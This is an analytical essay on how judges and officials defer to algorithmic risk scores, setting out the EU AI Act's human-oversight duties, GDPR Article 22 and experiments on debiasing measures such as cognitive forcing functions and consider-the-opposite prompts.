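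None of this shows that Spanish staff check the scores carefully. We would expect retention rates of 95% and 97% if staff signed whatever appeared on the screen, but a good tool supplied with good information might produce the same rates. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to have officers rate a sample of cases before seeing the software's level, or look at what officers did in cases where a later review found the level was wrong.

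### Why American judges and Spanish officers may differ

The four settings differ in several ways that could affect deference.

| Setting | Who decides | Rule on departing from the software | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Judge | Allowed with a reason | Release rose 4 points out of a possible 37 |
| Dane County bail | Judge | Allowed freely | Followed the recommendation 70% of the time |
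| VioGén | Police officer | May raise the level but not lower it | Kept the level 95% of the time |
| RisCanvi | Prison staff | May confirm or modify the rating | Disagreed 3.2% of the time |

In the last column, Kentucky's figure measures a change in behaviour, while the other three measure agreement. The tasks also differ, because Spanish staff only confirm a rating, whereas a bail judge has to choose an action. She may agree with the software about a defendant's risk but still think the seriousness of the charge calls for cash bail. These differences alone could explain some of the apparent gap between the countries.

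Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so any account of why the settings differ is conjecture. The most obvious possible explanation is the decision-maker's status. Judges are legally expected to decide independently, and nobody in the courthouse can order them to follow a score. Police officers and prison officials work under superiors, who may question a change to an official rating but are unlikely to question a decision to keep it.

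Caseload seems to matter less than one might expect, given that busy people have more reason to accept a ready-made answer. Kentucky's judges decided bail in a few minutes and still often overrode the default. They may have had quicker shortcuts of their own. *Man and machine* describes a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni in which judges said they considered many factors when they set bail but relied almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended. In an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a rule that used only two factors best described about three quarters of participants' bail decisions. A judge who already follows the prosecutor has little use for a risk score. This would mean that judges readily defer to people rather than machines, which fits the preference for prosecutors' sentencing advice among Kennedy and colleagues' respondents.

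The default can't be the whole explanation either. Kentucky's law made release without money bail the default for most defendants, and judges often departed from it. Giving a reason may have taken little effort if a few words were enough. In VioGén, an officer who thinks the risk level is too high can't lower it.

Blame may work differently for Spanish police officers and Kentucky judges. If an officer keeps a low VioGén risk level and the woman is later killed, the officer can point to the software. An officer who raises the level commits colleagues to protecting someone the software rated as low risk. A Kentucky judge can also point to a recommendation to release, and Albright's results suggest that judges valued this cover. But it may not be enough for a judge who has to worry about appearing tough on crime, because an opponent can still attack her for the release.

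If so, judges should be more likely to follow harsh recommendations than lenient ones, since detaining a high-risk defendant both follows the recommendation and satisfies voters. Kentucky's law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so this can't be tested there. Trials like those in Wisconsin and Utah could test it, because the PSA recommends cash bail for some people.

Relying on a risk score can also undermine an official's legitimacy when the score misrepresents risk. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of scores in pretrial decisions, starts from this problem and notes that people generally regard the scores as objective. A judge who detains someone because of a discredited score may look worse than one who used her own judgment. Fear of blame could therefore push judges away from a tool after a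 public controversy, even if the same fear had drawn them to it when it was new.

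## What European law requires of human overseers

A Spanish police officer who confirms a VioGén risk level is doing what European Union law calls human oversight. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires this oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, courts and hiring. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a court buys risk software, the software company is the provider and the court is the deployer.

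### The duties in Article 14

Article 14 places most of its duties on the provider. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the system, such as a screen that hides the score until the judge has opened the file. It can also specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, such as a minimum time per case.

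The provider must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples and causes in this table show how each applies to a judge who is given a risk score.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example | Cause of deference it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot malfunctions | She knows how often people with a score of 60 are arrested again | Mistaken trust |
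| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a wrong score without checking it | Automation bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 60 means 60 people in 100, not a certainty | Mistaken trust |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She releases a man despite his high score | Belief that she has to follow the score |
| Interrupt the system or stop it safely | She has the software switched off after it mixes up two files | None directly |

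If Collins is right to blame exaggerated accuracy figures, the duty to explain the system's limits may be more useful than the duty about bias. But any accuracy figure given has to be right for the people who come before the court. The model in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment performed much worse on new students than in the practice cases.

Overseers need the power to override a system's output, but having that power doesn't ensure that they use it well. They must also be able to override in both directions, because Article 14 refers to disregarding the output "in any particular situation". If VioGén counts as a high-risk AI system, its rule that officers may raise a risk level but not lower it would be hard to reconcile with that wording.

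Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much a second person helps depends on why the first one makes mistakes. Suppose that each of two officers would accept a wrong match 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept it only 9% of the time. But a close resemblance between the suspect and the man in the footage may fool both officers, and the rate could stay near 30%. The check would also be weaker if the second officer knew that a colleague had already confirmed the match, because she might conform. In the German sentencing experiments, defence lawyers who had seen the prosecutor's demand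 passed its influence on to the judge.

This check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14 also does not require a second person to check a risk score or a proposed ruling.

The deployer's main oversight duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

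### When the duties reach courts

None of this binds a court yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then, amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act. For systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

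Courts fall under the earlier date because Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a separate deadline of August 2030 under the transitional rules for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A court that installs a tool before December 2027 might therefore not have to meet the oversight duties until August 2030.

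Some tools that influence judges may fall outside these duties. Annex III covers software intended for use by a judicial authority or on its behalf. If a lawyer buys predictive software and writes in her pleadings that 70% of courts refuse such claims, the judge sees the same figure as in Garapon's example, but Article 14 does not make the judge an overseer.

Article 6(3) leaves another gap by exempting systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The exception can cover software that detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that flags a judge's award as unusually high after she has drafted her ruling might qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people can still over-rely on such a system, and that the provider decides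 whether the exception applies. Agudo and colleagues' experiments support the first objection, since judging first did not stop people from giving up correct answers.

### The only bias the Act names

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is also the only psychological bias named in the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The phrase was already in the European Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on excessive confidence in AI, but the final recitals omit that explanation.

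Their main criticism is that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or to only one of the right ones. Automation bias depends partly on the screen and the instructions, which the provider controls. But it also depends on workload, training, tiredness, accountability and colleagues. The deployer has far more control over these; a software company can't reduce a judge's caseload, for example. Yet Article 14 puts the duty concerning awareness on the provider, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

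Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading the two articles together. If lawmakers considered the bias important enough to name, the "competence" and "training" that a deployer must ensure should include knowledge of it. This reading is plausible, but a court might not accept it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk of overcorrection. A provider worried about a fine could design its system to make overseers doubt every output. The deployer and the people affected would then suffer when overseers rejected good advice. This worry is realistic, because most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did poorly when they overrode the algorithm. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may reflect a preference for human autonomy, with lawmakers more willing to tolerate a person who wrongly rejects a machine's advice than one who wrongly follows it.

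The Act does not mention anchoring, but the words "over-relying on the output" are broad enough to cover a judge who lets a score pull her estimate too far. In practice, though, overseers who are warned about automation bias are told to watch for moments when they accept an output without thinking. An anchored judge does think, but she stays too close to the score. She may believe that she has resisted the machine, and the records would show that she departed from its score.

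Pressure to conform is harder to fit into the Act's wording. Garapon's judge, who gives in to the majority of her colleagues, may know that she is doing so, and making her aware of a bias would not relieve the pressure. The same is true of a judge who detains a man because she fears press criticism if she ignores his score. The Act comes closest to addressing either problem in Article 26(2), which requires that overseers have "authority" and "support". A court could take this to mean that it must not penalise or rank judges for overriding the software, though the text does not say so.

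The omission therefore matters most for training designers. A provider could meet a narrow reading of Article 14 with a slide about automation bias and leave out the two explanations that best fit the situation Garapon described.

### Proving that an overseer was biased

A breach of these duties can lead to a substantial fine, but someone has to prove it first, and awareness is hard to prove because it is a state of mind. A provider might argue that it only had to supply information, not ensure that the overseer took it in. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, evidence of automation bias could count as evidence that the provider or the deployer had failed in its duty.

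But they add that a single decision will rarely prove bias, and Agudo and colleagues' first experiment shows why. When the machine was wrong, 63.2% of the people who saw its answer before judging misjudged the case, compared with 33.8% of those who had not yet seen it. If seeing the wrong answer never prevented an error, 53% of the errors in the first group would have happened anyway (33.8 ÷ 63.2). Even with an effect this large, a defendant could not show that the machine more likely than not caused the error in his own case.

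Researchers can detect the bias across many cases by giving people the same file with different machine outputs. A court could test its own judges this way, using invented files, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect such re-enactments to be too expensive and slow for most legal proceedings. They think the practical option for now is testimony from psychologists about the conditions in which people worked. An expert could look at what overseers were told, or use the system's logs to see how quickly they decided.

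Logs can also be misread. A judge who confirms a score in 20 seconds may not have opened the file, or may have read it the day before. The same ambiguity arose in a controlled experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists sped up during the session.

It is also hard to say what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring, in which a provider considers its system fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so it fails the test because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. Yet selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. It is therefore unclear whether an overseer who accepts the list has over-relied on the machine. The difficulty is greater in court, because the only way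 to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is through another legal procedure, such as an appeal.

### Judges as overseers

Courts that deploy high-risk software will have to choose someone to oversee it, and the obvious candidate is the judge who uses it. A judge "in the loop" reviews each output and decides whether to follow, disregard or override it. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) assesses the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to this task, and concludes that it is too big for them alone. Banks proposes a different way to involve judges in oversight, and argues that it would satisfy the Act and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

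Article 14's list of tasks supports this conclusion. Overseers must be able to detect malfunctions, and many malfunctions can't be detected from a single case. Suppose the software gives a score of 60 to a group of defendants whose true rate of rearrest is 45%. To detect the error by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% risk of a false alarm), a judge would need to know what happened to about 85 released defendants with that score. Most judges would take years to see that many, and they seldom learn what happened to any of them. An office that pooled results from a whole country's courts could find the error in weeks.

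A judge's motives and biases are a problem too. Banks discusses selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice when it matches what one already believes about a group of people. The racial gap in overrides that Albright found in Kentucky may be an example. An overseer should look for this behavior, among other things, but a judge who does it is badly placed to find it in her own work.

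*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) goes further, arguing that judges may lack full control over the systems they use and that dedicated bodies should oversee judicial AI, combining work on its design with human review.

Such a body could not replace the judge entirely. If a score is based on another man's convictions, the person reading the defendant's file is most likely to notice. It is probably best for judges to look for errors in individual cases and for a separate office to look for errors in the system.

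However, an office that monitors the software would need to record how often judges override it. If it published each judge's override rate, or passed the figures to whoever decides on promotions, judges would risk more by departing from the software, and the office would create the pressure to conform that Garapon feared. The office would therefore need rules about who may see its data.

### Other European rules on automated decisions

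Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and consent. On its face, the rule is easy to avoid by having a person sign off on the machine's decision.

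In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman had been refused a loan, and SCHUFA, which had supplied her credit score, argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when a consumer's score was too low.

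This test measures how much influence the score has, whatever the bank employee's reason for following it. It therefore covers anchoring, automation bias, conformity and fear of blame. It also covers reasonable reliance, because a loan officer who gives a highly accurate score almost all the weight, in line with the formula for combining estimates, still draws strongly on it. Article 22 thus protects people from automated decisions even when those decisions are correct.

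Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act, with overseers fully aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. A system can also fall under Article 22 but outside the AI Act. They think SCHUFA's scoring system probably isn't an "AI system" as the Act defines it, and the same may be true of simple checklists like the one Kentucky's court staff filled in by hand.

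A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not prove the strong influence that the SCHUFA test requires. The test also has limited reach in criminal justice, because a separate EU directive with its own rule on automated decisions applies instead of the GDPR when police and criminal courts process personal data to prevent or prosecute crime.

In December 2018 the commission on the efficiency of justice of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. One of the charter's five principles, "under user control", is that legal professionals should be able to review the data behind a result and should not be bound by it when a case has special features. This addresses a judge's belief that she has to follow the software, and might give her some protection if she departs from it.

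A study annexed to the charter comes closer to describing the moutonnier effect than anything in the AI Act. It warns that predictive tools could become almost prescriptive and standardise rulings around the average of other courts' awards. But the charter has no mechanism for detecting whether this happens.

Italy's binding Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings when courts use AI. Until the AI Act fully applies, the justice ministry must authorise the use of AI in the ordinary courts. The law prevents a court from formally delegating a ruling to software, but that was never Garapon's worry. A judge can let a score pull her estimate too far and still comply with the law, because she makes the decision herself.

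If the judge is solely responsible, fear of blame could lead her to check the file more carefully, because she can't say that the software decided. It could also lead her to follow the score more closely, because the score is the best defence she will have if something goes wrong. The Italian judicial council pays more attention to conformity in its guidance of October 2025, which raises concerns about tools that suggest the prevailing interpretation.

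### Awareness as a minimum

Article 14's defenders can reply that a law covering everything from exam marking to border control should not prescribe how to correct a particular bias. On this view, the duty of awareness is a minimum, and technical standards can add detail for each kind of system and change as research improves. Laux and Ruschemeier partly agree. They say the weak wording may reflect how little scientists know about what causes automation bias and how to correct it, and they put their hopes in the standards because Parliament is unlikely to rewrite the article soon.

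They propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, so that providers have to keep up with it. Ideally, this requirement would cover every relevant bias, including algorithm aversion, and bind deployers too. The rules could then cover anchoring without an amendment to the Act. The most rigorous version would require testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would accept the cost. A cheaper version would be a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

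Much therefore depends on the European standard on oversight, EN 18229-1, which is meant to turn the legal duties into methods that engineers and managers can follow. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), published in February by VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, describes the standard as "forthcoming". The Omnibus gives the drafters more time by delaying the duties for court software until December 2027.

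A checklist would be easy to audit, but it may not measure whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) accepts checklists as an established way to assess processes, but singles out effective human oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. An auditor can confirm that a court gave its judges an hour of training, but that doesn't show whether the judges now catch more of the software's mistakes. Experiments are needed to test whether warnings have any such effect.

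The content of a harmonised standard matters because the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the Act. If the standard requires only a notice about automation bias, the provider usually won't have to do more about it. A product standard can also do little about a court's caseload or how the court treats judges who disagree with the software.

A weak duty may even do some harm. The EU's data protection supervisor warns in EDPS (2025) that human oversight can lead both the organisations that deploy a system and the people affected by it to assume, without good reason, that the system will work reliably. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that the human reduces its risks. A court might buy a risk tool that it would otherwise have refused, because it expects a judge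 to catch the errors.

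## Oversight measures and how they have performed in tests

A judge's chance of catching a risk tool's errors depends partly on conditions the court controls, such as when she sees the score and what happens to her if she rejects it. Researchers have tested some ways of changing these conditions, mostly on volunteers. Other measures are still supported mainly by argument.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

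A court can have the judge record her own estimate before the software shows its score. This is meant to reduce anchoring, because she forms a view before seeing a number, and automation bias, because she has to read the file to form that view. The court can also delay the score or show it only on request. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

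Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the right ingredient. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it.

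The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is a rough estimate from the other two.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI, and they were no more accurate overall, apparently because they also rejected more good suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there was no clear evidence for preferring answering first to waiting or clicking.

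People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to prefer designs that helped them less when the AI was wrong. A court that adopts a forcing design is likely to receive complaints. Even a 30-second wait adds more than eight hours of work per 1,000 files, and in Rastogi and colleagues' larger experiment, extra time on its own hardly helped.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, these people got both the ingredient and its replacement right 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it, while other people improved only from 3% to 6%. On the ingredient alone, however, the two groups gained almost equally, so forcing seems to have helped both notice the AI's error.

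Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. That task resembles a bail decision much more than choosing ingredients does. *Who Does What?*, an article on the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing may worsen automation bias. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, many people who made their own judgment first gave up a correct answer after seeing the machine's.

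*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a stricter routine in which accountants write down their conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence before seeing a language model's output. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people cling to a wrong first estimate. The record would be useful even if it didn't affect anyone's judgment, because an auditor needs the first estimate to calculate a person's weight of advice.

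### Asking for reasons against the number

The "consider the opposite" technique is aimed specifically at anchoring and requires people to list reasons why the anchor is wrong. In *Designing to Debias* (2020), Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues tested a cheap online version on 1,221 public managers and employees in Britain. Participants saw a high or low number, then set a deadline for answering citizens' emails or rated an employee's performance. The number had less influence on those who had to give two reasons why it was inappropriate, although the benefit depended on the context.

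*The application of Federal and Texas State sentence ranges* (Wildermuth, 2008) found in a sentencing experiment that anchoring weakened even when people gave reasons in favour of the recommended sentence. Perhaps making people think about the case is enough to reduce anchoring.

Asking people to consider the opposite doesn't always reduce anchoring reliably or by much. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high anchor rated a supplier's performance on cost at 5.75 on average if they had to consider the opposite, and at 6.21 if they did not. The technique made no clear difference to their ratings of the supplier's service. The cost result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the technique increases anchoring.

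These experiments also provide little evidence about good advice. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that considering the opposite may work by making people split the difference or retreat to the middle of the scale. This improves their estimates if the number deserved no weight. But if a risk score of 90 is accurate, a judge who lists two objections and settles on 70 has made her estimate worse. A court could limit such errors by asking the judge for objections only when the score is far from the estimate she recorded beforehand.

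### Ranges and explanations

Software could show a range, such as 45 to 75, instead of a score of 60, to reduce the influence of a precise number and correct the belief that the machine is more certain than it is. The support for this is mostly argument. Adomavicius and colleagues' experiment with jokes adds some indirect evidence, since a display with only two possible values influenced people less than an exact number did.

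The ends of a range can act as anchors too. Wildermuth's participants gave harsher sentences when they used the Texas sentencing range than when they used the federal one. Sentencing ranges limit what a judge may choose, though, so participants may have been obeying the range rather than anchoring on it. A range also hides information. If defendants with scores of 50 and 70 both appear as "45 to 75", the judge can't see that one is more dangerous. Showing uncertainty may also not be enough to make people cautious. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and these people did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

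Explanations are meant to help people notice when the machine is wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes this to people weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. This would explain why Worledge and colleagues' law students did well with an assistant that highlighted the relevant passages.

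An explanation that people can't use may only reassure them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles, saw an AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose after they saw the answer and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. The sample is tiny, but a judge who became more confident without becoming more accurate would be harder to correct.

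### Warnings, training and written reasons

Warnings and training are meant to correct mistaken trust and people's ignorance of their own biases. They are easy to provide but have performed poorly in tests. The court-approved warning in Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment made no detectable difference to accuracy. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an educational intervention for public servants that failed to overcome anchoring.

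Training against cognitive error has had mixed results in medicine. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained to recognise cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on written cases designed to provoke those errors. In another study, training medical students in cognitive forcing did not reduce their mistakes. The successful training may have worked because it closely matched the test. If so, judges might learn more from examples of their own software failing than from a general lecture on bias.

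Warnings can be specific too. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants learned an AI's true accuracy, 85%, and that it could miss images that look easy to people. The second part was meant to keep them from abandoning the AI after one silly mistake. A similar warning could help a judge decide when to doubt the machine. A warning that says only that the software may be biased might lead her to discount every score, including the good ones.

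Many offices require a written reason only when someone overrides the software, and some also require a supervisor's approval, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring equally full reasons for agreement would remove this difference and might reduce deference that comes from saving effort or avoiding scrutiny. The case for this measure rests mainly on argument so far, although Wildermuth's finding that reasons on either side weakened anchoring offers some support.

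Writing reasons takes time, and an official who signs 50 decisions a day will soon use a stock sentence to agree with the software. Requiring reasons can also do harm. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite a study in which asking politicians to justify their decisions made them less able to reach informed ones. A court could test whether to require reasons for every decision or only for overrides by randomly assigning judges to one of the two rules and comparing how many of the software's errors they catch.

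### Protecting people who override

These measures do little for a judge who already thinks the score is wrong but fears the consequences of saying so. Her court could promise not to discipline or rank her for a reasoned override that turns out badly. The promise is meant to reduce fear of blame and the pressure to conform, but people have also mostly argued for this measure rather than tested it.

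Blame can also fall on officials who follow a machine. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who bought and sold such a system bear more responsibility than those who had to use it.

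If officials expect blame whichever way they decide, they will probably choose whatever is easiest to defend. Protection should therefore cover reasonable agreement with the machine's recommendation as well as reasonable overrides. This protection could also shelter careless or prejudiced decisions, such as overrides that favour white defendants. A court could limit this by examining patterns across hundreds of cases without punishing judges for a single bad outcome. If the protection works, the gap between judges' private estimates and their decisions should shrink.

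### Green's case against relying on review

Green doubts that better interfaces or training can make human oversight work. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches fail because people are bad at judging which outputs to reject. For example, police in London thought that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were.

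He also thinks the task is close to impossible. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *Loomis* contains a related contradiction. The court allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because the judge would have given the same sentence without one, but a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

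Green's second objection is political: a promise of human review makes a bad tool look safe, as the EU's data protection supervisor also thinks, and gives the agency someone to blame. He would require agencies to justify in writing why a decision needs an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the tool.

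The political objection holds even if some reviewers are good at their job. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping, since Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of a tool's errors. He also counts judges' frequent decisions to detain people against a tool's advice as harmful overrides, though some may reflect stricter values rather than bad predictions. But Angelova and colleagues' study allowed for differences in strictness and still found that overrides by most judges did harm.

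### When a person and a machine do better together

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of whether adding a person helps. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a judge does with a risk score.

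When people were better than the AI at the task, people working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who knows birds can spot the AI's mistakes, but people who detect fake reviews barely better than chance can't tell which of its answers to reject. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

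The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether to detain or release a defendant, human-AI combinations performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations performed 0.19 standard deviations better, though that gain could be due to chance.

Newer AI does not seem to have changed the main result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled an almost entirely different set of 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the work. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked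 only 30 papers at each stage. The 0.35 figure also rests on 171 of the 1,955 effects, so it is less certain than the size of the database suggests.

The "better of the two" is a demanding standard because researchers pick it after seeing the results. If people and AI are about equally good, chance determines which scores higher, which makes the standard slightly too high. A court choosing software may not know in advance whether it or the judge would be more accurate. The court may also need a judge for reasons other than accuracy, such as a defendant's right to be heard. The meta-analyses suggest that keeping the judge as a reviewer can reduce accuracy when the software is good, but for these reasons they don't show that courts should remove her.

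A court has the best chance of gaining from review if its judges already do the task well, have information the software lacks, and can check its output. It could also divide the work, for example by having software check whether a creditor sued in time while the judge decides whether a witness is honest. Dividing the work is promising but barely tested. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could be due to chance.

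### A reviewer who adds errors

A good machine is hard to improve by review, as a calculation shows. Suppose that software answers a yes-or-no question in 1,000 files, such as whether a debt claim met a legal deadline, and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every file and corrects 20 of the errors, but wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 right answers, or about 28. The number of errors rises from 50 to about 58.

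She has left 97% of the right answers alone and caught 40% of the mistakes, which sounds respectable. But right answers are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so even a low rate of false alarms outweighs her corrections. To break even, she would have to catch as many errors as she adds:

break-even catch rate = wrong-override rate × (right answers ÷ wrong answers) = 3% × (950 ÷ 50) = 57%

The required rate falls quickly as the software gets worse.

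| Software's error rate | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible (297%) |
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 12% |

The reviewer might do better by overriding less often. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can distinguish two kinds of case and how readily she says "yes", and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses both measures to compare ways of presenting AI advice. In the theory's standard model, a reviewer who was equally able to spot errors but acted only on her strongest doubts would correct about 8 errors and add about 4, leaving 46. Some official guidance that Green cites treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that oversight has failed, but pressing this reviewer to override more would make her results worse.

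The calculation counts all mistakes equally, which a court may not want to do. If the software's errors wrongly deprive people of their homes and the reviewer's errors only delay a creditor's payment, her 20 corrections could easily outweigh her 28 mistakes. They would do so if the court considered the software's errors more than 1.4 times as bad as hers.

### How to audit an oversight rule

An auditor can estimate the catch rate by giving reviewers some files in which she has replaced the software's answer with a wrong one, and counting how many they correct. She also has to count how often they override right answers, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The altered files should be invented or already closed, so that nobody loses a home or goes to jail because of the audit.

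The planted errors must be rare, or reviewers will become more alert than they are in ordinary work. If the auditor plants ten errors per 1,000 files, she needs 10,000 files to plant 100, and even then a measured catch rate of 40% could be off by about ten points either way. The errors should also resemble the software's real ones. Reviewers may notice that a file contains someone else's convictions but miss a subtler mistake in how the software read the correct convictions.

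Blind second decisions show how much the software influences people. The auditor picks files at random and has a second official decide them without seeing the software's output or the first official's decision. Suppose officials reach the same answer as the software in 92% of files when they see its output and 84% when they don't. The output has then shifted about eight decisions in every 100 towards the software's answer. To find out whether the shift was an improvement, experts who also haven't seen the output should settle the files on which the two officials disagree.

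A court needs a trial to measure the effect of introducing a score, but a trial that alternates cases with and without the score, as in Dane County, can give misleading results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* argues that a judge may respond more to scores as she sees more of them.

Suppose that in 30 of every 100 cases, a score recommends release and the judge would otherwise detain. If she sees scores in half of her cases, she follows such a recommendation 40% of the time. If she sees them in every case, she gets used to relying on them and follows it 60% of the time. A trial that showed her scores in alternate cases would find 12 more releases per 100 cases with scores, but showing them in every case would lead to 18 more.

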